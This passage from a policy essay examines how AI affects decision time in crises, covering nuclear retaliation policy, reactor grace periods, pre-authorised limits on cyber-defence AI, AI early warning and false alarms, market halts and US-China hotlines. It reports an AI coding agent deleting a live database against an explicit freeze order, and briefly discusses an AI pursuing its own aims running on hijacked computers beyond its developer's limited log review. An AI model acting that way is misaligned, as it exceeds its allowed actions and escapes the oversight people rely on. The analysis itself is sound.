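The United States could also lose its land-based missiles by waiting, because they sit in silos at known locations. Winnefeld accepts that a first strike would probably destroy them, but would keep them as a backup and to preserve the option of launching them immediately. Falcone and colleagues are more optimistic, citing simulations by MIT researchers in which hundreds of these missiles survive. They also cite an analysis that found the United States would have more warheads per target after a Russian strike than before it, since many Russian silos would by then be empty. Even if Winnefeld is right about the silos, the United States could still retaliate with its submarines.

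The most serious objection is the risk to the chain of command. Winnefeld's scheme addresses much of this risk, because the president needs working communications mainly to cancel a delayed order after a false warning, when no warhead has destroyed anything. The scheme becomes dangerous if a false warning prompts a delayed order and the president or the command system is then lost before anyone can cancel it. Winnefeld considers the odds of all three happening minuscule.

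The odds of all three events happening together are minuscule if they are unrelated accidents. Falcone and colleagues describe how an adversary could cause all three deliberately, by faking a warning on several systems to provoke the order and then disrupting communications. They reply that the delay gives officials time to find another channel. This answer is reasonable if the attacker can block only one or two channels, but weaker if AI makes it easier to block many at once.

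A surviving president might also be unable to reach the forces after a real attack. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, argues that the methods American commanders use to estimate how reliable their command system is may give them false confidence that it would work under nuclear attack. If so, riding out the attack is riskier than it looks, because it depends on a new order getting through. The delayed order avoids that problem, but it launches the missiles if the president falls silent. Which policy is safer therefore depends on whether a government has more to fear from a mistaken launch or from being unable to retaliate.

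### Keeping the lights on by hand

In December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers remotely, cutting off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. The manual controls let the companies restore service before they had found and removed the intruders. A utility that had removed its manual controls, or had too few people who knew how to use them, might have had to clean its computers before restoring power.

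Payments need a similar fallback. Few people in Sweden still use cash, and the central bank has pushed banks and shops to let customers buy food, medicine and fuel by card during a data outage of up to seven days. The terminal stores each payment and sends it once the connection returns. Until then nobody can check whether the customer has the money, so the shop or the bank risks a loss and the amounts have to be small.

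AI contributes little to either of these reserves, which are valuable because they work when the computers fail. They also cost money in years when nothing goes wrong, which makes them an obvious target for budget cuts.

### How reactors give their operators time

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and the fuel can melt if nothing removes that heat. Designers therefore let machines act first. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a "grace period" in its 2022 safety and security glossary as the time during which a safety function keeps working without any action by staff. Grace periods typically last from 20 minutes to 12 hours. They can come from automatic equipment or from physical properties such as the amount of heat the containment building can absorb.

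Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation sets out what engineers often call the 30-minute rule in *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024). If a fault could become dangerous in less than about 30 minutes, safety systems should start automatically, and no one should need to intervene for about the first half hour. Operators then need enough time to detect and diagnose the problem and to plan and carry out a response. The guide quotes IAEA advice on safety analysis, which gives the example of assuming that control room staff take no helpful action for 30 minutes and that staff elsewhere in the plant take none for 60.

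Western European regulators start the clock at the event that causes the fault, while ONR starts it when operators learn of the fault. If the instruments take ten minutes to reveal a fault, ONR's rule requires the equipment to cope alone for 40 minutes.

The British rules also call for designs that prevent operators from cancelling a correct automatic safety action, though operators may start a safety system themselves. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shows why. Emergency cooling started automatically, but operators cut the flow within minutes because an instrument reading led them to think the system held too much water, and about half the core melted.

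Newer designs allow much longer than the half-hour rule requires. The Westinghouse AP1000 cools itself mainly through gravity, stored energy and the tendency of hot water to rise, and uses batteries and compressed air to work some of the valves. *Regulatory Treatment of Non-Safety Systems*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reviews the design against a standard of 72 hours without operator action or outside help. The core cooling system can last those 72 hours even if the plant loses both its outside power and its ordinary backup power, according to another NRC document. After that, staff may need pumps to refill the water supply.

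These natural forces are weak, so a valve might stick where a pump would have pushed it open. The NRC found that testing had reduced but not eliminated the uncertainty about the passive systems, so it also oversees the most important powered systems that back them up.

A grace period also covers only the accidents that its designers considered. The IAEA's *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991) explains that engineers must specify those accidents, and a limit on radiation, before they calculate the grace period. It also advises against calling a plant "walkaway safe", since people might take the phrase literally. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, as intended. The tsunami then flooded the backup generators and some of the batteries, and fuel in one reactor began to melt within hours. An intelligent attacker is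 a greater problem than a tsunami because it can search for an accident that the designers did not consider.

### What Iron Dome did for Israeli leaders

Missile interception stretches the idea of a holding action because it cannot be undone, but it still leaves people to decide whether to escalate. Israel's Iron Dome, in service since 2011, tracks short-range rockets, calculates where each one will land and fires only at those that threaten populated areas or other protected sites. People living close to Gaza may get 15 seconds' warning, so there is no time to debate each interception. Supporters say that by keeping casualties low, the system gives Israeli leaders time to consider alternatives to a ground invasion.

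The best evidence that automatic defenses can buy time for human decisions comes from November 2012. Israel reported that Iron Dome intercepted about 85% of the rockets it engaged. Israel had massed troops for an invasion, but accepted a ceasefire after eight days. In the previous Gaza war, before Iron Dome, Israeli troops had entered Gaza a week after the bombing began.

The 2014 war is evidence against this. Iron Dome was more extensive by then, but Israel still invaded nine days after its air campaign began. The government's stated reason was the tunnels Hamas had dug under the border, which interceptors cannot stop. Three wars are too few to isolate the effect of one weapon, especially since Egypt and the United States were pressing hard for the 2012 ceasefire.

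Some experts also doubt the interception rate. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, studied videos of the 2012 interceptions and concluded that most interceptors approached at angles from which they could rarely destroy a warhead. He put the success rate at 10% or less and credited sirens and shelters with saving lives. Israeli officials reject his analysis. If he is right, any time Israel's leaders gained came largely from civil defence.

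Iron Dome probably gives leaders some extra days when rocket casualties are the main pressure to act. It helps much less when they are worried about something else, and the protection lasts only as long as the supply of interceptors. Some Israeli critics argue that the relative calm let successive governments postpone any political settlement over Gaza.

### Letting machines act within limits

Cyber defenders have begun to design holding actions for AI, much as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a pre-authorised "action envelope", in which a person accountable for the results decides in advance which steps the machine may take and how far it may go. The machine acts at once within these limits, and people review a sample of its actions afterwards. Any other action needs approval first, and if it cannot wait, the machine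 may not take it.

Ghanem would judge each type of action by five criteria. The most important is whether people can undo it, and how quickly, because "reversibility converts an error into a cost". The others are:

- how much harm a mistake would do
- whether a competent person has time to review the action
- whether something independent of the AI can check it
- whether an attacker could manipulate the information behind it.

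Under these criteria, an AI could block a suspicious internet address without approval if the block expired automatically. It could isolate a live server without approval only if the organisation had tested automatic restoration. Otherwise, a person would have to approve each case. Only people could change the limits on what the AI may do without approval.

Reversibility matters because a reversible action usually costs less if the alarm is false, so weaker evidence can justify it. Suppose that isolating a server for an hour costs a company $10,000 in lost business, and that an intrusion would cost $5 million if it spread. If isolation reliably stops the spread, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real intrusion exceeds 0.2%. Wiping the server might cost $1 million in lost data, so the company should want at least a 20% chance before doing that. An AI can therefore isolate the server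 on weak evidence and leave the decision to wipe it to people, who can use the hour to gather better evidence.

*SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a defence system that works this way. It may isolate an email or cut off a user's session on its own, but it needs human approval to wipe data or destroy a login credential. For every action it proposes, it must write a reversal script that an analyst can run with one click. It first tests each action on a simulated copy of the network to catch mistakes such as quarantining the only working DNS server. That server translates names into internet addresses, and much of the network would stop working without it.

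Telling an AI to be careful is a poor substitute for this kind of design. Ghanem describes a publicised 2025 trial in which an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database despite an explicit order to freeze all changes. The company recovered the data from a stored copy. In response, the vendor separated live data from development work, improved recovery and added a mode in which the agent could plan but not act.

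### Whether this is machine tempo under another name

A sceptic could say that an envelope only hides the delegation trap, because the machine still acts faster than people can judge each step, and approving a category of actions months earlier is not the same as deciding what to do today. This is partly right, since nobody decides whether to isolate a particular server when the machine does it.

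A holding action leaves people free to decide what to do next. After an AI disconnects a server, its owner can still reconnect it, investigate or strike back, whereas an automatic counterattack would have committed the owner to a conflict. This argument for holding actions works only if people can reverse the step before it does serious harm, the AI has no authority to go further, and a person chose the limits with a real understanding of what they allow.

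People must also be able to step in while the machine is acting. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) proposes measuring this ability by estimating, from logs and staffing records, how likely a qualified person is to override the AI within a set time. The approach comes from self-driving cars, which may drive themselves only under specified conditions. An organisation would declare which systems its AI may touch, when, with what kinds of data and by what means. If staff fail a rehearsal of undoing the AI's actions, or take too long, the AI loses its authority to take those actions until staff pass. Unlike ONR, Kang and colleagues want people to be able to overrule the machine at any moment. This difference is probably because cooling a shut-down reactor is nearly always right, whereas disconnecting a server may itself cause harm.

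In one of their hypothetical cases, an AI sees files being renamed in bulk on an important server, a common sign of ransomware, and isolates the machine. But staff are carrying out an approved data move, and the quarantine interrupts a service that customers are using. The organisation has good records, a person could have intervened in time, and staff can undo the quarantine. The only failure is that nobody told the AI about the planned move. Customers still lose their service, which for a shop means some lost sales. If the server handled emergency calls, restoring it an hour later would not undo the harm.

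Even when an action is easy to withdraw at its source, its effects elsewhere may be hard to reverse. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers could not download the correction, and technicians spent days repairing them by hand. Kang and colleagues cite the outage as an example of security software disrupting the services it protects, although no AI had mistaken normal activity for an attack.

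Attackers can also exploit a low threshold for isolating servers. If a one-in-500 suspicion is enough, someone who can fake that much evidence can make the company shut down its own systems. In the example above, a hundred fake alarms a day would cost $1 million. A limit on how many servers the AI may isolate in an hour would contain the loss, but it would also leave some servers connected during a real attack on many of them.

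Limits may also loosen over time. Ghanem expects organisations to handle growing volumes of work by widening the limits, and wants them to record who approved each change. That makes someone accountable, but it does not remove the competitive pressure to approve. A company could let its AI isolate servers, then cancel passwords, then disable a supplier's access, with a plausible reason each time, and end up with an AI that can stop most of its business.

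The test of reversibility works least well between rival states. Suppose during a crisis an AI finds malicious software in a military communications network and disconnects several ground stations. The network's owners can reconnect them in minutes, and the step is within limits officials approved long before. But the rival sees military communications go quiet and may conclude that an attack is coming. If the rival fires in response, reconnecting the stations will not help. Before approving such a step, officials would need to consider whether the rival could tell a quarantine from preparations for war.

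## Watching rivals for earlier warning

Governments use satellites, radar and intercepted communications to look for preparations for war, and AI can search far more of this material than human analysts can. If it spots an attack sooner, people have longer to decide. But leaders can't safely act on a warning until someone has checked it, and a warning from an AI may take longer to check.

### How AI could speed up a warning

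Infrared satellites detect the heat of a ballistic missile's engine at launch, and radar detects the missile some minutes later, once it has risen above the horizon. American computers already process both kinds of data with little human help. Austin Long, a nuclear policy specialist at MIT, thinks AI could assess a possible attack faster by comparing these readings with records of earlier launches. In a paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), he adds that AI could quickly take in other intelligence, such as how ready an adversary's forces are and where they patrol.

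The United States already uses "classic" AI, which follows programmed rules, to combine early-warning data from several command centres, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a report on a workshop of nuclear and AI specialists. The federation's policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* suggests that AI could give leaders more time by processing large volumes of satellite, radar and signals data. Neither Long nor the memo estimates how many minutes this would save.

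### The illusion of buying time

In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) call this hope an illusion. They agree that leaders need more time during a missile attack, but doubt that AI would provide it, because people would have to spend extra time checking that the AI was right.

Tests can measure how often an AI is right, but not whether a particular alarm is real. Even a highly accurate system may occasionally report missiles that do not exist. Acting on one such mistake could start a nuclear war, so officials would have to check every alarm carefully, which could use up all the time the AI had saved.

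AI also makes mistakes that no person would make. Researchers in adversarial machine learning look for small changes to an image or signal that cause an AI to misread it, even though a person would still read it correctly. Amoroso and colleagues argue that nobody can yet rule out such errors in missile warning. Officers who have learned which readings tend to confuse people would therefore have little idea which might confuse the AI. A rival could also produce readings that confuse the AI on purpose.

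Finally, officials deciding whether to believe an alarm will want to know the reasons for it. With much of today's AI, even specialists can't fully explain how it reached a particular result, and trying to work that out during an attack would take still more time.

The argument amounts to a break-even condition. AI lengthens the decision window only if

time saved in detection > time added in checking

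In the earlier missile example, detection took 3 minutes, verification 10 and carrying out the response 9, which left the president 8 minutes to decide. If AI cut detection to 1 minute, the president would have 9 minutes if officers needed 1 extra minute to check the alarm, but only 5 if they needed 5 extra minutes. Even instant detection would save just 3 minutes, so any system that adds more than 3 minutes of checking leaves the president less time to decide.

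The condition is much easier to meet in slower contests. Hackers have often gone unnoticed for months, so a company that finds them 100 days sooner can spend a week investigating the alarm and still be 93 days ahead. The objection is therefore strongest for missile warning, the use that advocates of AI early warning mention most.

Amoroso and colleagues do not measure how long the extra checking would take, and it might be short. Officers already have to check alarms from the present system, which is largely automatic. Long considers the risk of a false alarm from AI "likely modest" compared with the current risk. Engineers could also design the AI to show officers the raw infrared and radar readings behind each alarm, so that they could judge the evidence without understanding the AI.

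Long's confidence depends partly on the quality of the historical data. Sensors have recorded many missile tests but never a large nuclear attack, so nobody can test the AI on a real one. AI systems often do badly when conditions differ from those in their training data, and a war between nuclear powers would look very different from missile tests.

### Why most alarms would be false

How much checking an alarm needs also depends on how often real attacks occur. Suppose, for illustration, that one happens every 100 years on average, and that an AI gives one verdict a day and catches 99.9% of real attacks. The table shows how reliable its alarms are at different error rates.

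| False alarms on days without an attack | False alarms in 100 years | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day in 100 | 365 | 0.3% |
| 1 day in 1,000 | about 37 | 2.7% |
| 1 day in 10,000 | about 4 | 21% |
| 1 day in 100,000 | about 0.4 | 73% |

In the second row, the AI is right on 99.9% of days, yet about 36 of every 37 alarms are false. A century has about 36,500 days and an attack comes on only one of them, so even a tiny error rate produces many more false alarms than true ones. If attacks are rarer than one a century, the percentages in the last column are even lower.

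A real system would also give verdicts far more often than once a day. If it gave one every minute, it would have 1,440 chances a day to raise a false alarm. To keep false alarms down to one day in 1,000, it could be wrong only about once in 1.4 million verdicts.

An alarm with a 2.7% chance of being real still deserves attention, because the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is only 1 in 36,500. It could justify waking the president or calling more officers to their posts, but not firing missiles, which nobody can recall after launch.

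If the chance of an attack rises to 1 in 1,000 on any given day during a crisis, an alarm from the same AI has a 50% chance of being real, and leaders would be right to take it more seriously. But the AI might also make more mistakes when both sides are moving forces in unusual ways, and the alarm would then deserve less trust than this calculation suggests.

### Independent sensors and earlier signs

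A second, independent sensor can remove most false alarms. In November 1979, someone loaded a training exercise into the live computers at NORAD, and screens showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and dismissed the warning within minutes.

Suppose a second sensor is as accurate as the AI in the table's second row, and officers act only if both raise an alarm. If their errors are unrelated, both will raise a false alarm on the same day about once in 2,700 years, and a joint alarm has a 96% chance of being real. But if 5% of the first sensor's false alarms have a cause that also fools the second, that chance falls to about 35%. The cause might be a faulty software update or a cyberattack on both systems.

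If one AI fuses the satellite and radar readings into a single verdict, a fault in that AI affects both, and officers lose their independent check. A safer design would let each sensor raise its own alarm and use AI to compare them. Officers would still have to wait for the radar, which would use up some of the minutes that faster detection was meant to save.

Warning of an attack days before it starts would avoid most of this trouble. If analysts notice preparations 72 hours ahead and spend 48 hours confirming them, leaders still have about a day to decide. The Federation of American Scientists reports that presenters at the 2025 workshop were less concerned about AI output that people can check without time pressure than about output meant to support a rapid decision.

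Companies already claim to provide such warnings. Fortune (2024) reported that Rhombus Power, an American contractor, used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months in advance with 80% certainty. MizarVision, a Chinese company, says it tracked the American build-up before the operation to capture Venezuela's president "months in advance", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). MizarVision does not disclose its data sources.

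These are successes that the companies chose to advertise. Judging their methods would require knowing how many attacks they predicted that never came. American intelligence agencies were also warning allies about Ukraine in late 2021, so it isn't clear how much time Rhombus added.

Preparations are also harder to interpret than a missile launch. A government may mass troops for an exercise, as a bluff, or before it has decided whether to attack. Some attacks need few visible preparations, because several countries keep missiles in silos and on submarines ready to fire at short notice. Earlier warning is therefore less useful against a surprise missile attack, which leaves leaders only minutes to respond, than against an invasion or a long military build-up.

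### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military nearly acted on a false warning that AI had helped to write (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, CNN). According to an intelligence report that circulated in the military, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The military made plans to intercept the ship.

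According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and got the contents of the shipment wrong. The analyst used AI again to help write up the result in the military's usual format, so it looked like normal analysis.

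Two of CNN's four anonymous sources said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air. Officials then looked more closely at the intelligence, found the mistake and called off the operation. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

Nobody has independently confirmed CNN's account of the episode, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying and did not say where it was going, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Keating's *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (2026) notes that it is also unclear how officials eventually found the error. On 22 September, IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reported that three senior Democratic senators had asked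 for inspectors general to investigate.

If the account is right, people had enough time to check the report, but they checked it properly only at the last moment. A cargo ship takes days to reach port, and the military could have questioned the analyst before sending aircraft. If the report had been a missile warning, checking it that late would have been useless.

Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs a crisis simulation program at Stanford's Hoover Institution and used to be an Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who didn't question where their information came from. She said AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see its sources. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* similarly warns that AI in sensors and intelligence systems may give leaders facing nuclear decisions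 false confidence in what they are told, even if a person still makes the final decision.

A simple rule requiring analysts to mark which statements came from an AI and attach the original documents might have stopped the report sooner. A colleague could then have compared the claim about the cargo with the manifest. CNN found that different parts of the US military and intelligence agencies use different systems and procedures, with no single standard for verifying information from AI.

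### An AI adviser in a simulated crisis

Experts in a crisis exercise had the opposite reaction to AI and questioned it at length. In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) had technology and regional specialists work through an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan. The group was offered a hypothetical AI assistant that could suggest military actions and explain their likely consequences.

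The experts immediately wanted to know how the assistant worked and why it made its recommendations, and to compare its advice with that of the people around the table. The assistant could search data quickly, but it also gave them more advice to weigh and more material to check.

A rival's AI could also slow officials down. The scenario included a fake video of Chinese security forces arresting Taiwan's president. Officials would need time to check whether it was real, and the public might demand a tougher response in the meantime. Even after proving the video fake, officials might have fewer options than before.

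Chivvis and Kavanagh thought extra discussion could be worth the delay when an AI raises an option nobody has considered. They also expected training to reduce delays, since officials who already know where a tool is reliable can spend less time questioning it in a crisis.

The evidence is thin. It comes from a single workshop with an imaginary AI, and the findings came out in June 2024, when AI was much less capable. Some participants in the 2025 workshop had a different worry, that AI analysis might encourage leaders to decide faster and so speed up a conflict. Both effects are possible, since people will spend time checking an AI they distrust but may act before they need to if they trust it too much.

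### When better watching makes a rival hurry

Surveillance that gives one country more time to decide can leave its rival with less. Countries that hide missiles on submarines or trucks can safely wait before responding only as long as an enemy can't find the missiles. The policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists warns that AI able to detect or track these forces could make a country doubt that it could still retaliate, which could start an arms race.

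In the missile example, a country whose hidden missiles can survive for a day has 23 hours and 38 minutes to decide. If it comes to believe its rival can find and destroy them all, it must decide before the first warheads land, which leaves 8 minutes. The rival may have gained only a few minutes for itself.

Tracking a truck well enough to destroy it is difficult. At 40 kilometres an hour, it could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of its last known position by the time a missile with a 30-minute flight arrives. The attacker needs to watch it almost continuously and update the missile's target in flight, or use many warheads. AI could help mainly by picking out the right truck in a constant stream of images, a task that would take too many human analysts.

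A small improvement in tracking can matter more than a large one. Suppose a country has 100 mobile missiles and believes that 10 survivors would be enough to deter an attack. If its rival can destroy 50, the country can wait. If the rival can destroy 90, the country has just enough left. If the rival can destroy 95, the country has too few and may plan to fire on warning. It will not know exactly how many the rival can destroy, so it may change its plans as soon as it suspects that the rival is close to leaving it with too few.

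Specialists worry most about China. According to the Federation of American Scientists, some participants in the 2025 workshop thought China was building more nuclear weapons because it feared for the survival of those it had. American AI that searches sensor data and images could threaten China's mobile missiles, and its submarines are relatively noisy, which makes them easier to find. China might also use AI to predict where American sensors will look and hide its missiles better, and then neither side would gain much.

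The Federation of American Scientists reports that participants at a second meeting, in February 2026, discussed how a country in this position might feel it had to use its weapons before losing them. Its leaders might also automate more of the launch process to try to keep up. Either response would leave its rival with less time too.

A government that wants both sides to have more time could therefore prefer sensors that detect launches to sensors that track launchers. An infrared satellite can warn of an attack by detecting a missile's engine, without revealing where launchers are parked. But governments can't easily keep tracking technology to themselves or agree to do without it. MizarVision says it can follow the transport of American medium-range missiles in Asia "in real time", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. If that is true, a private company can already do some of this tracking.

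### What outsiders can see of a rival's AI

Governments may also want early warning of a rival's progress in AI itself. Large computing sites are hard to hide because satellites can photograph their buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. A site's electricity supply also sets a rough upper limit on how many chips it can run. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, 100,000 chips need 150 megawatts, about as much as a small city.

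It is much harder to find out what the computers are doing. A site may be training a new model or answering customers' questions, and both use a lot of electricity. If its engineers discover a method that needs half as much computing, they can train a better model without any visible change to the building.

| What outsiders can observe | What they can learn | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, cooling and power lines | Roughly how much computing the site could support | Who uses it and for what |
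| Electricity use and waste heat | How heavily the site is running | Whether it is training a model or serving customers |
| Chip purchases | Roughly how many chips the owner has | Smuggled chips and rented computers |
| Answers from a public model | What that model does when tested | Stronger models that the company has not released |
| Cyberattacks and other actions | Some of what the attacker can do | How much a person helped |

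Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, explains in a paper for the Federation of American Scientists why inspectors can't count chips the way they count nuclear material. The IAEA can say roughly how much enriched uranium or plutonium could be enough for a weapon. No similar figure exists for computing power, because an AI's abilities also depend on its data, its design and how its developers trained it.

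Panda adds that a breakthrough might go unnoticed for some time. After the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, American aircraft detected radioactive material in the air, but analysts still disagreed about whether it came from a weapon. President Truman appears to have doubted for years that the Soviet Union had the bomb. A new AI model leaves no radioactive traces, so rivals might learn of it only when its owner announced it or used it against them, unless they had spies or, under an agreement, inspectors inside the company.

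An AI pursuing its own aims would be even harder to watch from outside, because it might have no separate computing site and run instead on its developer's machines or on computers it had broken into. The developer can record what the AI does, but at Anthropic, for example, people read only a tiny fraction of such records. Even a complete record would show the AI's actions but not necessarily its aims.

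Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much a rival government relies on AI in its military decisions. In the Taiwan exercise, participants had intelligence that China had let an AI make decisions without human approval. They struggled to interpret China's moves because they could not tell whether a person had chosen them. Chivvis and Kavanagh cite a separate experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg, in which people were more willing to retaliate for an accidental killing of Americans if the weapon used AI than if only a human operator was involved. A malfunction in a rival's AI could therefore provoke a harsher response than the same mistake by an officer, and satellites would not show which had happened.

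## Slowing a crisis once it has begun

Once a malfunction or a misread signal has started a crisis between two sides, it is too late for better sensors to help, and people gain time only if events slow down. Stock exchanges have more practice at slowing events down than governments do. Computers became faster than human traders long ago, and exchanges have since tried both halting trading and making speed less profitable.

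### Halting a market

In the flash crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. A mutual fund company had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 index of large American companies, worth about $4.1 billion. The program kept its sales at 9% of the trading volume in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the contracts and passed them to one another. That raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one stretch of 14 seconds, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

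Then an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise. Five seconds was too short for anyone to work out what was happening, but the pause helped because it interrupted the machines' reactions to one another and gave buyers' orders time to arrive.

The pause in futures trading did not protect the shares themselves, which trade in separate markets. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in many shares, but orders could go to other exchanges that had not. Some shares sold for a cent, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

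American regulators responded with rules that bind every exchange. If a stock's price moves too far too fast, trading in that stock stops for five minutes. If the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, the whole stock market usually stops for 15 minutes.

These halts have a mixed record. The market-wide halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and trading restarted in good order each time. But on 16 March the index still closed down 12%, because the bad news was real. On 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 halts in individual shares and funds made it harder for traders to tell what the funds were worth, and may have prolonged the disorder.

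China had a worse experience with trading halts. Under a rule that took effect on 4 January 2016, a 5% fall in the stock market paused trading for 15 minutes and a 7% fall ended it for the day. People who expect a pause may hurry to act before it starts, and many traders apparently did, selling while they still could and pushing prices closer to the limit. On 7 January the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the rule that night.

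### Making speed worth less

Trading halts don't stop firms from competing on speed. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, proposed removing the profit from being fastest. They studied a futures contract in Chicago and a fund in New York that both track the S&P 500. When the price of one moves, the price of the other is briefly out of date, and the fastest trader profits from the difference. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. The profit from each one hardly changed, so firms kept paying for more speed. One company spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between the two cities, which cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13.

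A lead of one microsecond can win this race because exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Budish and colleagues propose instead collecting orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and matching them all at a single price. A trader who is one microsecond ahead then has an advantage only if the news breaks in the last microsecond of the interval, a 1-in-100,000 chance. Otherwise the rivals' orders land in the same batch, and the traders have to compete on price.

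In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim wrote that matching orders in batches would probably make small flash crashes less likely, since more orders would be available to absorb a sudden sale. No major American stock exchange has replaced continuous trading with batches. Taiwan's exchange switched to continuous trading in 2020, after years of matching orders every few seconds.

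Some exchanges have tried delaying orders with a "speed bump". The American exchange IEX sends incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled fibre, which delays them by 350 microseconds. Edwin Hu, an economist at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, found that trading costs fell slightly across the market after IEX became a full exchange in 2016. In 2015 the Canadian exchange Alpha introduced a delay of one to three milliseconds but let some orders skip it. Researchers found that conditions for traders worsened on rival exchanges. The results may differ partly because Alpha exempted some orders from the delay.

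All of these measures need someone who can make everybody wait. An exchange owns the computer that matches orders, so no trader can get ahead of it, and a regulator can impose one rule on every exchange in the country. The measures worked least well where traders could avoid them.

### What governments can copy

No authority can make two hostile governments wait. If one side holds its fire for an hour, the other can use that hour to attack, and nobody can undo a missile strike afterward. An AI pursuing its own aims would not be party to any agreement.

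Governments can still apply the idea behind batch auctions by reducing what the faster side stands to gain. The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis* warns that the military advantage of rapid offensive moves could tempt China to attack American forces pre-emptively, or lead the United States and Taiwan to appear to be preparing to strike the Chinese mainland. Schelling's remedy, forces that can survive a first strike, reduces that advantage without the rival's consent. A pause requires both sides to agree, so they have to be able to talk.

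### Hotlines

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, one of Nikita Khrushchev's most important letters took about 12 hours to reach President Kennedy in full. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline the next year. It carried written messages, which were harder to mistranslate than speech and gave each leader time to think before replying. According to War on the Rocks, the two governments used the hotline dozens of times, and in 1983 US defence secretary Caspar Weinberger called it "invaluable in major crises".

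The links between Washington and Beijing have worked less well. The two governments announced a phone line between their leaders in 1998 and added a Defense Telephone Link in 2008. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh report in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that calls on the leaders' line went unanswered after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. Calls on the defence link require 48 hours' notice. China left it unused in 2022, when the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and in 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. Crisis Group finds that these links and regular defence talks have contributed to stability overall, though the two governments have implemented them imperfectly.

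A hotline gives leaders more time to decide mainly by helping them verify what happened sooner. Suppose an AI agent running on Chinese computers shuts down an American port, and Washington plans to retaliate within 24 hours. Investigators need three days to find out whether anyone ordered the attack. If a Chinese official who understands the system can explain the fault and send the system's records within two hours, American experts have most of a day to check the explanation. If the call required 48 hours' notice, it would come a day after the retaliation.

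Records that the other side can check matter as much as the hotline call itself. A government that had ordered an attack would also say it was an accident, so an explanation that nobody can check gains little time. Once officials rely on a hotline, they may interpret silence as hostility.

### The US-China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which nearly match. The American one calls AI "SI", short for super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term.

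The channel was still only a concept later that month, according to Huxiu's *中美建立AI对话机制背景* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side, but China had not said who would answer on its end. The governments had also not agreed on who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security, or whether each could set its own threshold for reporting one. The commentary connects the deal with the false report about a Chinese ship that CNN had revealed eight days before the announcement, though neither government has made that connection.

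Elmgren and Koh had already proposed a design for such a channel. It would be voluntary and carry only technical facts about urgent incidents, such as a malfunction, a loss of control or the theft of a powerful model by criminals. Civilian agencies would run it, because governments usually cut military links early in a political dispute. Staff would exchange routine messages between emergencies, so that they would already know each other and the procedure when something went wrong. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren conclude from existing military maritime talks that the two countries can keep a dialogue going if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in it.

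Elmgren and Koh would exclude clearly hostile incidents that one government blames on the other, since arguments about blame could cause the channel to fail. But in the most dangerous cases, nobody yet knows whether an incident was hostile. Officials would have to use the channel before they knew, which is when they would be most reluctant to share records.

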